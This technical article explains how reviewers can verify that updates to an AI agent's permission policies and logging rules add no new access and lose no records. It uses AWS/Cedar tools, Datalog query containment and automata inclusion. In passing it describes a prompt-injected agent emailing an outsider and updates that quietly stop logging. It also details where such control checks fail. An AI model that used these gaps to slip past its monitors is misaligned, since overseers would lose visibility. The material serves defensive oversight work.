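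AWS also sells a comparison of this kind as a service called CheckNoNewAccess, which takes an existing policy and an updated one and returns pass or fail. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their name as owner. The updated policy omits the tag condition, so the check fails. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the policy editor also highlights the statement that grants the new access.

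An operator can run CheckNoNewAccess automatically before each deployment and compare every version with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version. If the reference is the policy that the reviewer approved in March, each later version passes only if it allows no access beyond that policy, however many updates came in between.

Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for agents, has its own comparison tool. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the tool's four possible answers, which come from searching for differences in both directions. The table compares them with the answers that the same two searches would give in the other two systems.

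| Does the new policy allow a call that the old one refuses? | Does the old policy allow a call that the new one refuses? | Cedar Analysis | CheckNoNewAccess | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent | Pass | Narrowing |
| No | Yes | Less permissive | Pass | Narrowing |
| Yes | No | More permissive | Fail | Expansion |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | Fail | Expansion |

The first search is enough to test for new behaviour, and the second can reveal that an update has broken something. In AWS's example, a single rule in a photo-sharing application lets users view and comment on any photo they own and on anyone's non-private PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits it into three rules for readability: owners may view and comment on their photos, everyone may view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may view or comment on private files.

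Cedar Analysis reports that the three rules are less permissive than the original, although they look equivalent. In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by deleting the third rule and adding "unless the file is private" to the second. The tool then reports that the old and new policies are equivalent. CheckNoNewAccess or Progent would have correctly accepted the faulty version because it allowed nothing new, and the developer would have learned of the fault from users.

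### Sound and complete answers

All these tools translate policies into formulas, and a faulty translation can give a wrong answer about a correctly written policy. A comparison is *sound* if containment holds whenever the tool reports that it does, and *complete* if every counterexample the tool reports is real. Soundness matters more for protecting an earlier approval, because a missed counterexample lets a new action through unexamined, while a false one takes up some of the reviewer's time.

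Cedar's translation is difficult because its rules can refer to stored facts, such as who belongs to which team. A counterexample therefore consists of a request and a set of facts. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a to-do list application. The original policies let every user create lists and see the lists they own, but forbid interns from creating any. A developer rewrites the policies and accidentally stops interns from seeing their own lists as well. The analysis finds a user named Aaron who could see his lists under the old policies but can't under the new ones. This counterexample depends on the stored fact that Aaron belongs to the interns team.

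*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework for proving that analyses of Cedar policies are sound and complete. The framework is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Soundness requires a proof that a policy and the formula it is translated into give the same decision on every request and every consistent set of facts. Torlak reports that the proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation during development.

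Completeness requires turning the solver's solution into a request that could really occur. A solution can contain impossible facts. In one of Torlak's examples, items such as courses can belong to categories, which can belong to larger categories, and the solver produces a category that contains itself. SymCert adds conditions that rule out such loops, but only for the items that the policies can access, because conditions on every conceivable item could make the solver time out or return "unknown". It then repairs the solution by keeping the solver's facts about those items and removing all other items from any category. Finally, it reduces the solution, which covers infinitely many items, to a finite list. Torlak proves that the policies give the same results on the repaired solution as on the original.

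Torlak used SymCert to build and verify five analyses in one working day. One of them tests containment, which means that a second set of policies allows everything a first set allows. A demonstration tool ran the analyses on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. Typical queries took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found likely authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications, such as rules that had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests. Each application had 2 to 15 policies, so the timings may not hold for much larger sets.

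The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they do not cover the version that AWS runs in production, which is a separate program in another language. AWS tests that program daily against the verified one on random inputs. Most other tools still offer weaker guarantees. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, so some of the differences it reports may not be real. *The Soundness and Completeness of Margrave* (Greenberg, Marks and colleagues, 2005) proved both properties for Margrave's algorithm, but only for a subset of XACML.

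### What AgentCore Policy checks

AWS made AgentCore Policy, the gateway product that applies Cedar rules to agents, generally available on 3 March 2026. The product checks the tool, arguments and user's identity for each tool call that an agent sends through the gateway, and blocks the call unless a rule permits it. It also hides a tool from the agent if the current rules would refuse every call to it.

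AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may apply a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter. But the model supplies the quantity in its call, so the policy can reject a call with a quantity of 12 but cannot check whether a quantity of 60 matches the customer's order.

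When an operator attaches a set of policies to a gateway, AgentCore Policy also checks for logical errors and rejects the set if it finds any. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first rule never has any effect.

These checks look for faults within the new set of policies. To see whether the new set also allows more than the old one, an operator can compare them with the open-source Cedar Analysis tool. AWS gives the example of another discount rule, which originally allowed discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order included a limited-edition product. The updated rule withholds the discount only if the order includes a limited-edition product and exceeds 200 items. The extra condition narrows the exception, so the rule allows more even though it seems stricter.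 For example, the agent can now discount an order for 73 limited-edition items. Cedar Analysis classifies the discount rule as more permissive and the refund rule as unchanged.

### Describing and counting the difference

When containment fails, the reviewer may need more than a single counterexample. Gap containment can still hold if every new path is auditable, but to check this the reviewer needs a description of all the calls that the update newly allows.

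*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that produces such descriptions for cloud policies. It starts from the same condition as the other tools, "allowed by the new policy and not by the old", and derives an exact text pattern for the files and other resources affected. This pattern can be unreadable. In an example where a musician shares some songs and lyrics, the pattern for a single policy has more than 4,000 characters. A language model therefore proposes a shorter pattern, and the tool measures how much it overlaps with the exact one. If the overlap is below a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the exact pattern instead.

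This safeguard is necessary because the model's summaries are sometimes wrong. When Vatsa and colleagues had the model summarise newly allowed access for 340 pairs of policies, 298 of the summaries matched the exact pattern, but 25 had little or no overlap with it. For reviews where a mistake would have serious consequences, they recommend accepting only summaries that match the pattern perfectly.

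Forty-one graduate students and software engineers also compared an old and a new version of a policy, which looked different but allowed the same requests. Working from the policy text, only 18 recognised that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none. With PolicySummarizer, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. The participants saw the same policies twice, always without the tool first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Even so, their first attempts suggest that reading two policies side by side is a poor way to establish that they allow the same requests.

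Most of the policies in their tests came from altering 41 real ones. Among 546 pairs of original and altered policies, the altered one was more permissive in 302, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The solver timed out on the other 26. A reviewer who applied Progent's rule to these pairs would let 174 updates through and examine 346, plus the 26 that timed out.

A reviewer can also measure how much two policies differ. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) defines the relative permissiveness of two policies by the number of requests that only the first allows and the number that only the second allows. A program called a model counter computes both numbers by counting the solutions to the formula without listing them. Text arguments can be of any length, which would make many counts infinite, so the analyst has to set a maximum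 length. Vatsa and colleagues used 100 characters for Amazon's policies and 250 for Microsoft's and Google's.

The number of calls an update adds is easy to misread. If an agent can issue refunds in whole dollars, raising its limit from $100 to $101 adds one call. If the refund tool also accepts a note of up to two characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, the same update adds 9,121 calls, because each possible note counts separately. An analyst can avoid this by counting only distinct values of the relevant argument, here the amount. Even then, the count does not measure harm, since one new payee may matter more than a million new file names. Counts can help a reviewer decide which changes to examine first, but changes with small counts still need examination.

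### Limits of comparing policies

The comparison has to include every policy that affects a decision. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that analysing policies separately and combining the answers can give a wrong result. In their example, a user role called Ace in one account requests access to photos stored by another account. The policy on the photos grants access to Ace's account but does not mention Ace, so on its own it does not allow the request. But AWS grants the request if Ace's own policy also permits it, because an account can pass its access on to its members.

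Progent also lets an organisation set a permanent policy that takes priority over the policy for each task. Suppose the permanent policy has one rule, which forbids payments, and a task policy allows them. If the organisation deletes its rule, the agent can make payments. Comparing the permanent policy alone before and after the deletion shows no change, because Progent blocks unmentioned calls by default, so that policy allows nothing in either version. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the permanent one, but this does not follow from their algorithm, which passes any call the permanent policy does not mention to the task policy. The algorithm does guarantee that calls the permanent policy forbids stay blocked.

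Comparing two policies can also miss changes to the facts a rule depends on. Suppose a Cedar rule lets an agent email anyone in the group "approved outsiders", and an employee adds a newspaper to the group. Cedar Analysis would still report that the March and April policies are equivalent, because the rule's text has not changed and the tool compares how the two policies treat the same facts. A reviewer therefore has to compare the group's membership separately or treat it as part of the policy.

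The two policies must also refer to the same tools. Comparing them by name makes every call to a renamed tool look newly allowed, unless the reviewer first matches the old and new names. A broad rule can cause the opposite error, making a newly allowed call look as if it was allowed before. Cedar lets an operator write a rule that permits every action without naming any, and such a rule makes a tool added in April appear to have been allowed in March. The reviewer should therefore count a call as allowed in March only if its tool existed then.

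A comparison of written rules also assumes that each tool works as described and that no call bypasses the check. It cannot predict how often the agent will take each permitted action. When Progent blocks a call, it prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments, so a stricter policy may make the agent more likely to take permitted actions that are poorly logged.

The formulas also contain nothing about records, so an update whose only change is to stop logging the recipient passes all of these checks. After establishing exactly which calls are new, a reviewer still has to find out what each call, old or new, will leave in the log.

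## Comparing logging rules by query containment

The operator's logging rules determine what a call leaves in the log. When a rule concerns one call at a time, such as "log every email over 5 megabytes", a reviewer can compare its old and new versions with the solver method used for permissions. Other rules depend on several events, such as "log every session that reads a client file and then emails an outsider". To apply this rule, the software has to combine the file read, the file's classification, the email, the recipient's status and the order of events. A rule like this is a database query, and database researchers have known since the 1970s how to check whether one query finds everything that another finds.

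### A logging rule as a query

Suppose the harness keeps the events of each session in temporary tables and, when the session ends, writes a permanent log entry only if the rule selects that session. In the notation of Datalog, a rule language developed for querying databases, the rule is:

Log(*s*) ← Read(*s*, *f*, *i*), ClientFile(*f*), Email(*s*, *a*, *j*), Outsider(*a*), Before(*i*, *j*)

The arrow means "if" and each comma means "and". The rule selects session *s* if the session read some file *f* at step *i*, *f* is a client file, the session emailed some address *a* at step *j*, *a* belongs to an outsider, and step *i* came before step *j*. A repeated letter stands for the same thing throughout, so the two appearances of *s* ensure that the same session read the file and sent the email.

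In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) already write rules for agents in this form. Their system records messages, tool calls and results as facts, and uses Datalog rules to block actions. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted content and sensitive data influenced it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also translates an agent's execution trace into Datalog facts and rules, to determine whether sensitive information could have reached an outside vendor.

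The logging rule is a *conjunctive query*, meaning a query that only joins conditions with "and". One query is *contained* in another if, on every possible database, each answer to the first is also an answer to the second. A reviewer may find a counterexample by running both rules on last month's sessions, but can't prove containment this way because next month's sessions may differ.

### Which rule must contain which

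Suppose that in April the operator wants fewer log entries and adds a condition to the rule. It now selects a session only if the agent sent the email "to an address looked up in the same session":

Log(*s*) ← Read(*s*, *f*, *i*), ClientFile(*f*), Email(*s*, *a*, *j*), Outsider(*a*), Before(*i*, *j*), LookedUp(*s*, *a*)

For logging, the reviewer wants the old set inside the new one, so that every session the March rule would have logged still gets an entry. This is the reverse of the check for permissions, where the new set should be inside the old one so that the update allows nothing new. Adding a condition to a permission rule therefore makes it safer, but adding one to a logging rule can make it miss sessions.

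In this example the new rule is contained in the old one, because any session that meets all six conditions also meets the first five. A reviewer who reused the permissions test would therefore approve the update, but would reject one that logged more sessions than before.

If the old rule's query is contained in the new rule's, every session the old rule logged still gets an entry, but the entries may be less informative. Suppose both rules log only session numbers, the old rule for sessions that email an outsider and the new rule for sessions that email anyone. An entry then no longer shows that the recipient was an outsider. Containment therefore does not establish that the entries still determine a verdict.

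### Freezing one rule and running the other

There are infinitely many possible databases, but for conjunctive queries a single small one is enough. The method comes from Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*. To test whether the old rule is contained in the new one, a reviewer takes these steps:

1. Replace each variable in the old rule with a made-up constant, and enter the rule's conditions as facts in an empty database. This is known as *freezing* the rule.
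2. Run the new rule on this database.
3. If the new rule selects the frozen session, containment holds. If it does not, the frozen database is a counterexample.

Freezing the March rule gives five facts: session *s*₀ read file *f*₀ at step *i*₀, *f*₀ is a client file, *s*₀ emailed address *a*₀ at step *j*₀, *a*₀ belongs to an outsider, and *i*₀ came before *j*₀. The April rule also requires that *s*₀ looked up *a*₀, which is not among these facts. The April rule therefore selects nothing from them, so the March rule is not contained in the April rule.

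The frozen facts describe a session in which the agent reads a client file and then emails an outsider whose address it never looked up. The agent might have taken the address from an instruction that an attacker planted in the file. The March rule would have logged this session, but the April rule does not.

*Proof of the theorem.* Let Q₁ be the frozen query and Q₂ the other. Suppose first that Q₁ is contained in Q₂. Q₁ selects *s*₀ on its own frozen database, because the database holds exactly the facts Q₁ requires. By containment, Q₂ selects *s*₀ too.

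Conversely, suppose that Q₂ selects *s*₀ on the frozen database. Then some assignment *h* of Q₂'s variables to frozen constants turns every condition of Q₂ into one of Q₁'s conditions, and sends the session that Q₂ logs to *s*₀. Such an assignment is called a *homomorphism* from Q₂ to Q₁. Now take any database on which Q₁ selects some session. An assignment *g* then matches Q₁'s variables to values in that database. Applying *h* and then *g* matches Q₂'s variables to values in the same database, so Q₂ selects the same session. ∎

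Chandra and Merlin state the result for equivalence, which is containment in both directions. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025) gives this short proof for containment.

The theorem also lets an operator simplify a rule safely. Chandra and Merlin give a query with nine conditions on six variables, all about one table, that is equivalent to checking whether the table has any rows. They prove that every conjunctive query has a shortest equivalent form, unique apart from the names of its variables. Checking a simplification matters more now that language models rewrite queries. Sternbach and Cohen (2026), in *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?*, cite an industrial study in which language models proposed more than 3,100 rewrites of production queries, and roughly a third of the rewrites changed the results.

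"Every possible database" includes some that the agent could never produce. If containment holds on all databases, it holds on the real ones, but a failure may be a false alarm. Suppose the mail tool refuses any address that the agent has not looked up in the same session. Every real email then has a matching lookup, and the April rule misses nothing. The reviewer therefore adds the fact that the tool guarantees, that *s*₀ looked up *a*₀, to the frozen database. The April rule then selects *s*₀, and the update passes as long as the tool enforces that restriction.

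Operators usually have several logging rules and log a session if any one of them selects it. The test extends to such a set of rules, called a *union* of conjunctive queries. The old set is contained in the new set exactly when each old rule is contained in some single new rule. This is because if the new rules together select the frozen session, at least one of them selects it, and the theorem applies to that rule.

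### Amounts, missing values and exceptions

The test may not work when a rule includes a comparison such as "amount below 200". Suppose the old rule logs every session that makes a payment, and the operator replaces it with two rules, one for payments below 200 and one for payments of 200 or more. Every payment is still logged, although neither new rule contains the old one. The test can't show this because the frozen payment's amount is a made-up constant that can't be compared with 200.

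Comparing even two single rules may require several test databases. In an example adapted from the University of Washington lecture, an agent can revise a refund before issuing it. The old rule logs a session that changes a refund from *x* to *y* and then from *y* to *z*, where *z* is greater than *x*. The new rule logs a session that raises a refund in a single change. The old rule is contained in the new one because a refund that rose overall must have risen in at least one of the two changes. But which change raised it depends on *y*, and no single homomorphism covers both possibilities. The reviewer has to test five databases, one for each way of ordering *x*, *y* and *z* with *x* below *z*, counting ties.

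The number of orderings rises quickly with the number of amounts, and ten amounts have more than 100 million, counting ties. Sternbach and Cohen show that many of the resulting databases are redundant. In a banking example with six variables and eight numerical constants, checking one well-chosen database is enough to decide containment.

The difficulty of checking containment also depends on the form of the comparisons. Afrati and Damigos (2025), in *Semi-interval Comparison Constraints in Query Containment*, show that a single homomorphism is enough if the containing rule, here the new one, uses only limits such as "at most 200", whatever comparisons the old rule makes. The same is usually true of strict limits such as "below 200", but the problem can become as hard as the general case when the two rules share constants in particular ways.

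Missing values cause a different failure. Suppose the old rule logs every session that sends an email. The new version also matches each recipient against the full table of emails, so that the operator can count how many sessions wrote to the same address. With complete data, the new version still logs all of those sessions, because every email matches itself. But SQL, the standard database language, never treats one missing value as equal to another. If the mail tool does not report a recipient, that email does not match even its own row, and the session drops out of the log.

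A reviewer can find this fault by running the new rule on versions of the frozen database with some values removed. The known method tries every combination of removable values. Sternbach and Cohen prove that a smaller selection is enough, and in one example they reduce 64 databases to 2.

When a condition contains "not", an update can pass the simple test and still lose records. Suppose the old rule logs every payment, and the new rule logs only payments without an approval. The frozen database contains one payment and no approvals. Datalog treats unlisted facts as false, so the new rule selects the payment and the test passes. But the update stops logging approved payments. The theorem covers only conditions that require a fact to be present, so for conditions with "not", a reviewer must also test databases with the relevant facts added.

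### Delegation and recursion

An agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, which can hand it on to a third. If the first agent reads a client file and the third emails an outsider, a rule that looks for both events in one agent's session finds nothing. A rule could instead require two delegations in a row, but a chain of three would then escape it. To cover chains of every length, the operator needs a rule that refers to itself:

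Reaches(*x*, *y*) ← Delegates(*x*, *y*)

Reaches(*x*, *z*) ← Delegates(*x*, *y*), Reaches(*y*, *z*)

Under the first line, an agent reaches any agent it delegates to directly. Under the second, it also reaches any agent its delegate reaches. A definition that uses itself in this way is *recursive*. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog partly because it allows recursion, which they need to trace influence through messages and tool results and to follow chains of approval and delegation.

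A recursive Datalog program always finishes running on a finite database, but no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such programs, whether one is contained in the other. Shmueli (1993) proved this in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* using context-free grammars, which are finite lists of replacement rules that generate strings of symbols. Shmueli turns each grammar into a Datalog program and stores each string as a chain of labelled links in a database. The first program is contained in the second exactly when the second grammar generates every string that the first does, and no algorithm can decide that for all grammars.

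Containment becomes decidable again when only one side is recursive. If the old rule is not recursive, the reviewer can freeze it and run the new program as before. Wijsen (2010), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries in Datalog Programs*, gives an example that carries over to delegation. The old rule selects pairs of agents three delegations apart. The new program links agents two delegations apart and then joins those links into longer ones, so it can build only chains with an even number of delegations. Freezing the old rule gives a chain from agent 1 through agents 2 and 3 to agent 4. The old rule selects (1, 4), but the new program finds only (1, 3) and (2, 4), so it does not contain the old rule.

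In the opposite case, an operator replaces a recursive rule with a fixed list of ordinary ones, perhaps to speed up logging. Barceló, Romero and Vardi note in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?* that containment is then decidable but 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time is an exponential of an exponential.

Containment is also decidable, with similar worst-case complexity, for two recursive programs if every relation they define has only one argument. The email rule of Palumbo and colleagues fits this restriction because it uses recursion only to label individual events as tainted or secret. The Reaches relation takes two agents as arguments, so it falls outside the restriction.

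An operator can avoid recursion by limiting the length of delegation chains. If the harness limits chains to three delegations, three non-recursive rules cover every case, one for each length. If an update raises the limit to five, the reviewer must check that the new logging rules also cover chains of four and five delegations.

Some updates to recursive rules are easy to approve even without such a limit. If the new program keeps every old rule, only adds others, and has no rule containing "not", it still finds everything the old program found. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that checks on fully recursive policies are not always complete, so a reviewer may get no answer for a particular pair. The reviewer should then treat containment as not shown, as when a solver returns "unknown".

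### What the check costs

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Containment of conjunctive queries is in NP because a reviewer can quickly check a given homomorphism. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a method that decides containment quickly in every case would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Map colouring shows why the problem can be hard. Suppose the old rule selects any three agents that have each delegated to the other two. The new rule has one variable for each country on a map, and requires the agents assigned to neighbouring countries to have delegated to each other. If we ignore which agents the rules return, the old rule is contained in the new one exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The three frozen agents act as the colours. *Quantum Computing for Query Containment of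 Conjunctive Queries* (2026) notes that containment is NP-complete even for yes-or-no queries on a single two-column table, like the delegation table here.

When rules include comparisons between values, the containment problem moves to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of problem classes with NP on its first level. The reviewer now needs a homomorphism for every ordering of the values, and this "for every, there exists" pattern characterises the class Π₂ᵖ. Van der Meyden proved in *The Complexity of Querying Indefinite Data about Linearly Ordered Domains* that the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which settled a question open since 1988.

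Allowing "or" inside a rule has a similar effect. A rule with ten conditions, each offering two alternatives, expands into 1,024 ordinary rules. Sagiv and Yannakakis (1980) showed in *Equivalences Among Relational Expressions with the Union and Difference Operators* that testing equivalence is Π₂ᵖ-complete when the alternatives stay nested rather than expanded.

| Old and new logging rules | Cost of deciding containment | Source |
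|---|---|---|
| Conditions joined by "and" | NP-complete | Chandra and Merlin |
| A list of such rules | NP-complete | University of Washington |
| "Or" nested inside rules | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Sagiv and Yannakakis |
| Comparisons between values | Π₂ᵖ-complete, but in NP for many simple limits | Van der Meyden; Afrati and Damigos |
| Missing values | Π₂ᵖ-complete, but NP-complete for yes-or-no queries | Sternbach and Cohen |
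| Old rule not recursive, new rules recursive | Decidable | Wijsen |
| Old rules recursive, new rules not | 2EXPTIME-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Both recursive | Undecidable | Shmueli |
| Unrestricted "not", "some" and "every" | Undecidable | University of Washington |

The entries differ in what they rule out. Undecidability means that no future algorithm will handle every pair of recursive programs. NP-completeness does not show that containment needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, does need it. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The proof was machine-checked, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It is still unknown whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time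 algorithm (the P versus NP question).

These are also worst cases, measured as the rules grow. The March rule has five conditions and the April rule six, and neither uses a table twice, so there is at most one way to match them. The search can become long only when a rule mentions the same table many times, and even then containment takes only polynomial time if the new rule's conditions do not form loops. Running a short rule is also fast. In customer-service tests by Palumbo and colleagues, their system typically checked an action against its Datalog policy in less than a millisecond.

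Sternbach and Cohen observe that some SQL checkers can prove two queries equivalent but return no counterexample when they fail. Others search for a counterexample among databases up to a certain size, and establish nothing about larger ones. A reviewer needs neither kind for short rules without recursion, comparisons, missing values or "not", because any database system can run the new rule on the old rule's frozen facts.

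## Comparing sequences of actions when permissions depend on history

A permission can depend on what an agent did earlier in a run, just as a logging rule can. If a policy lets an agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 per call, the agent can make ten payments of $5,000, and a check that looks at one call at a time will allow them all. *Trident* (2026), which describes a system for securing agents, uses a case like this to argue that a policy has to keep track of earlier calls.

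Some rules require prior approval. In a retail example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), the agent's call runs only after the customer confirms it on a trusted screen, and only once. Other rules depend on an earlier result. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Nobody can write the payee or the amount into the policy beforehand, because the agent learns both from the transaction history. The policy makes the agent list the transactions first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

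Developers often want rules of this kind. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub projects active in 2026. In 90 per cent of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. Over 40 per cent contained nested conditions.

### A wider permission that blocks legitimate work

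In an example from Shivakumar, Priya and Gao's *Agenra* (2026), an agent has to delete objects A and B once each. Its policy is an ordered list of two permissions. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. The enforcement software counts each call against the first permission that covers it and still has a use left. The operator then widens the first permission to allow one deletion of either object.

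| Deletions, in order | Original policy | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allowed | Allowed |
| B | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | Blocked |
| A, then A | Blocked | Allowed |
| B, then B | Blocked | Blocked |

After the change, deleting A first uses up the wider permission, and the remaining one does not cover B. The agent can no longer finish its task in that order, but it can delete A twice, once under each permission. Comparing single calls would miss both effects, because each version allows the agent to delete A and to delete B.

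The example also works in reverse. Suppose a reviewer approved the wide version, and the operator later narrowed its first permission to B alone. The agent could now delete A and then B, which it could not do before. When permissions run out, narrowing a rule can allow a new sequence of actions.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would not remove the problem. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used only once. If the agent starts with A, the software must use up one of them without knowing what comes next. Using up the first blocks a later B, and using up the second blocks a later C. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this argument to Barth and Mitchell, who had found similar losses in licences for digital media.

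### Inclusion between sets of sequences

*Trident* uses L(P) for the set of call sequences that a policy P allows from the start of a run. The set includes unfinished runs, so it also contains every beginning of each sequence. If P is the approved policy and P′ the updated one, the update allows no new sequences when L(P′) ⊆ L(P). Any sequence that only P′ allows is a counterexample. In the deletion example, neither set contains the other, because "A, then A" is only in the new set and "A, then B" is only in the old one.

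The sets can be infinite, but a reviewer can often compare them using *finite automata*, machines that have a limited number of states and move between them as events occur. The current state records the part of the history that the policy depends on, such as whether an approval is outstanding.

Suppose the March policy requires a fresh approval for each payment, while the April policy allows any number of payments after the first approval. Each policy becomes a machine with two states, "waiting" and "approved". In March, a payment returns the machine to "waiting". In April, the machine stays in "approved". The reviewer runs both machines on the same events and looks for a point where only April accepts the next one:

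1. Both machines start in "waiting" and accept only an approval, which moves both to "approved".
2. Both now accept a payment. Afterwards, April is still in "approved", but March is back in "waiting".
3. April accepts a second payment and March refuses it. The counterexample is "approval, payment, payment".

The reverse search finds no sequence that only the March policy allows. The April policy is therefore strictly more permissive, although both policies involve the same two kinds of event.

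The search always ends, because two machines with *m* and *n* states have at most *m* × *n* pairs of states to visit. The same method handles limits on the number of calls. A policy that allows at most ten emails needs eleven states, one for each possible number of emails sent so far, from zero to ten. If an update raises the limit to twelve, the search finds the eleventh email, which only the updated policy allows.

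### Machines with several possible next states

The search is harder when the old policy's machine is *nondeterministic*, meaning that one event can lead to more than one state. Tiffany and colleagues write policies as patterns, such as "read the inbox, then send an email, or read the inbox, then save a file". After the agent reads the inbox, it could be following either branch. Their software tracks both branches and blocks a call only if neither permits it.

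A reviewer who compares a new policy with this one has to do the same, pairing each state of the new machine with a set of states of the old one. A machine with 20 states has more than a million such sets. *Efficient reduction of nondeterministic automata with application to language inclusion testing* (2017) notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Comparing policies with wildcards is also PSPACE-complete.

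Once the reviewer has examined a state of the new machine together with a set of old states, they can skip the same new state paired with any larger set that contains the first, because extra old states can only make the new machine's moves easier to match. *An Efficient Finite Tree Automata Library* (2012) describes this *antichain* method for a more general kind of machine. The method often saves work, but the worst case remains hard.

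*Simulation* is a test that takes less computation. A simulation is a collection of pairs of states, one from each machine. For every pair, whenever the new machine accepts an event, the old machine must be able to accept the same event, and the resulting states must also form a pair in the collection. If the collection includes the pair of starting states, the old machine can follow the new one through any run, so inclusion holds. *Simulations and Antichains for Efficient Handling of Finite Automata* (2017) explains that a program can compute a simulation in polynomial time, but that inclusion can hold even when no simulation pairs the starting states.

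The simulation test can reject a harmless update, as the inbox policy shows. Suppose an update rewrites the policy as "read the inbox, then either send an email or save a file". The two versions allow exactly the same sequences. But once the agent has read the inbox, the test must pair the new machine's state with one branch of the old policy, and neither branch allows both options. This cannot happen if the old machine is deterministic, because each sequence then leads to only one state.

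### Arguments and nested tasks

The checker in *Trident* handles calls with arguments, such as addresses and amounts, by combining the walk through pairs of states with an SMT solver. Each step in a policy specifies a tool and a condition on its arguments. A policy can also save a value for later use, such as the sender of an email, so that a reply may go only to that address. At each pair of states, the solver looks for a call that the inner policy accepts and the outer one refuses. If it proves that no pair has such a call, the outer policy accepts every sequence that the inner policy accepts.

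In the paper, a language model wrote the inner policy for a single task, and the outer policy is either a limit on that task or a permanent policy from the administrator. Reviewing an update would mean using the April policy as the inner one and the March policy as the outer one. The check always finishes, but it gives no certificate if the solver times out or returns "unknown".

This guarantee requires that a call match at most one step in any state, which keeps the machines deterministic. It also requires that a run set each saved value only once, and that later conditions test only whether something equals that value or belongs to a set. A running total of payments would break these rules, so the example policy instead limits the number of payments and the size of each.

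Tiffany and colleagues made the opposite choice and let conditions be arbitrary Python functions, which can even call a language model to check whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Software can enforce such a condition during a run, when it can examine the actual email, but no general method can compare two such conditions beforehand.

Nested tasks cause another difficulty. An agent may start a subtask that starts another, and each must finish before the one that started it. A finite automaton can't track this nesting to unlimited depth, because each level needs more states. A *pushdown automaton* can, because it adds a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first removed. But inclusion is undecidable for pushdown automata in general, as *On the Expressive Power of 2-Stack Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2008) notes.

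Inclusion becomes decidable again if the events determine when the machine adds to or removes from its stack. An operator could arrange this by making the start and end of every subtask a separate event. *Beyond Language Equivalence on Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) describes the problem as EXPTIME-complete, so deciding it can still take exponential time. Capping the depth of nesting, like capping the length of delegation chains, reduces the problem to one about finite automata.

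### How Agenra certifies a revision

Shivakumar and colleagues built Agenra, a policy language and enforcement system for permissions that run out. Each permission names an action, the resources it covers, any limits on arguments, and how many times it can be used. A call needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. The system deducts a use from both permissions before the tool runs and does not restore it if the call fails.

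They separate two properties of an update. *Client preservation* means that the new policy still allows every workflow the old one allowed, given the same results from the tools. In the notation above, this is L(P) ⊆ L(P′), the reverse of the test for new sequences. *Safety* means that the policy excludes a stated set of forbidden outcomes. Neither property implies the other. If the operator keeps the original deletion policy and adds a second permission for A at the end of the list, every old workflow is still allowed, but the agent can now delete A twice.

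Agenra can certify client preservation in two ways. One is a *structural certificate*, which breaks the update into edits known to be harmless to old workflows: raising a quota, adding permissions at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that no single call could both match. Overlapping permissions must stay in the same order.

Shivakumar and colleagues show that raising a quota never makes a policy run out sooner. This needs proof because a higher quota can change which permission a call uses. Suppose the new list has the same permissions in the same order, each with at least as many uses left as in the old list. When the old policy uses a permission for a call, the new policy uses either the same one or an earlier one that also covers the call. If they use the same permission, both lose one use, so the new policy still has at least as many left. If the new policy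 uses an earlier permission, the old policy must have already exhausted that permission, or it would have used it too. The new policy therefore still has at least as many uses of it left. The same argument applies to each later call.

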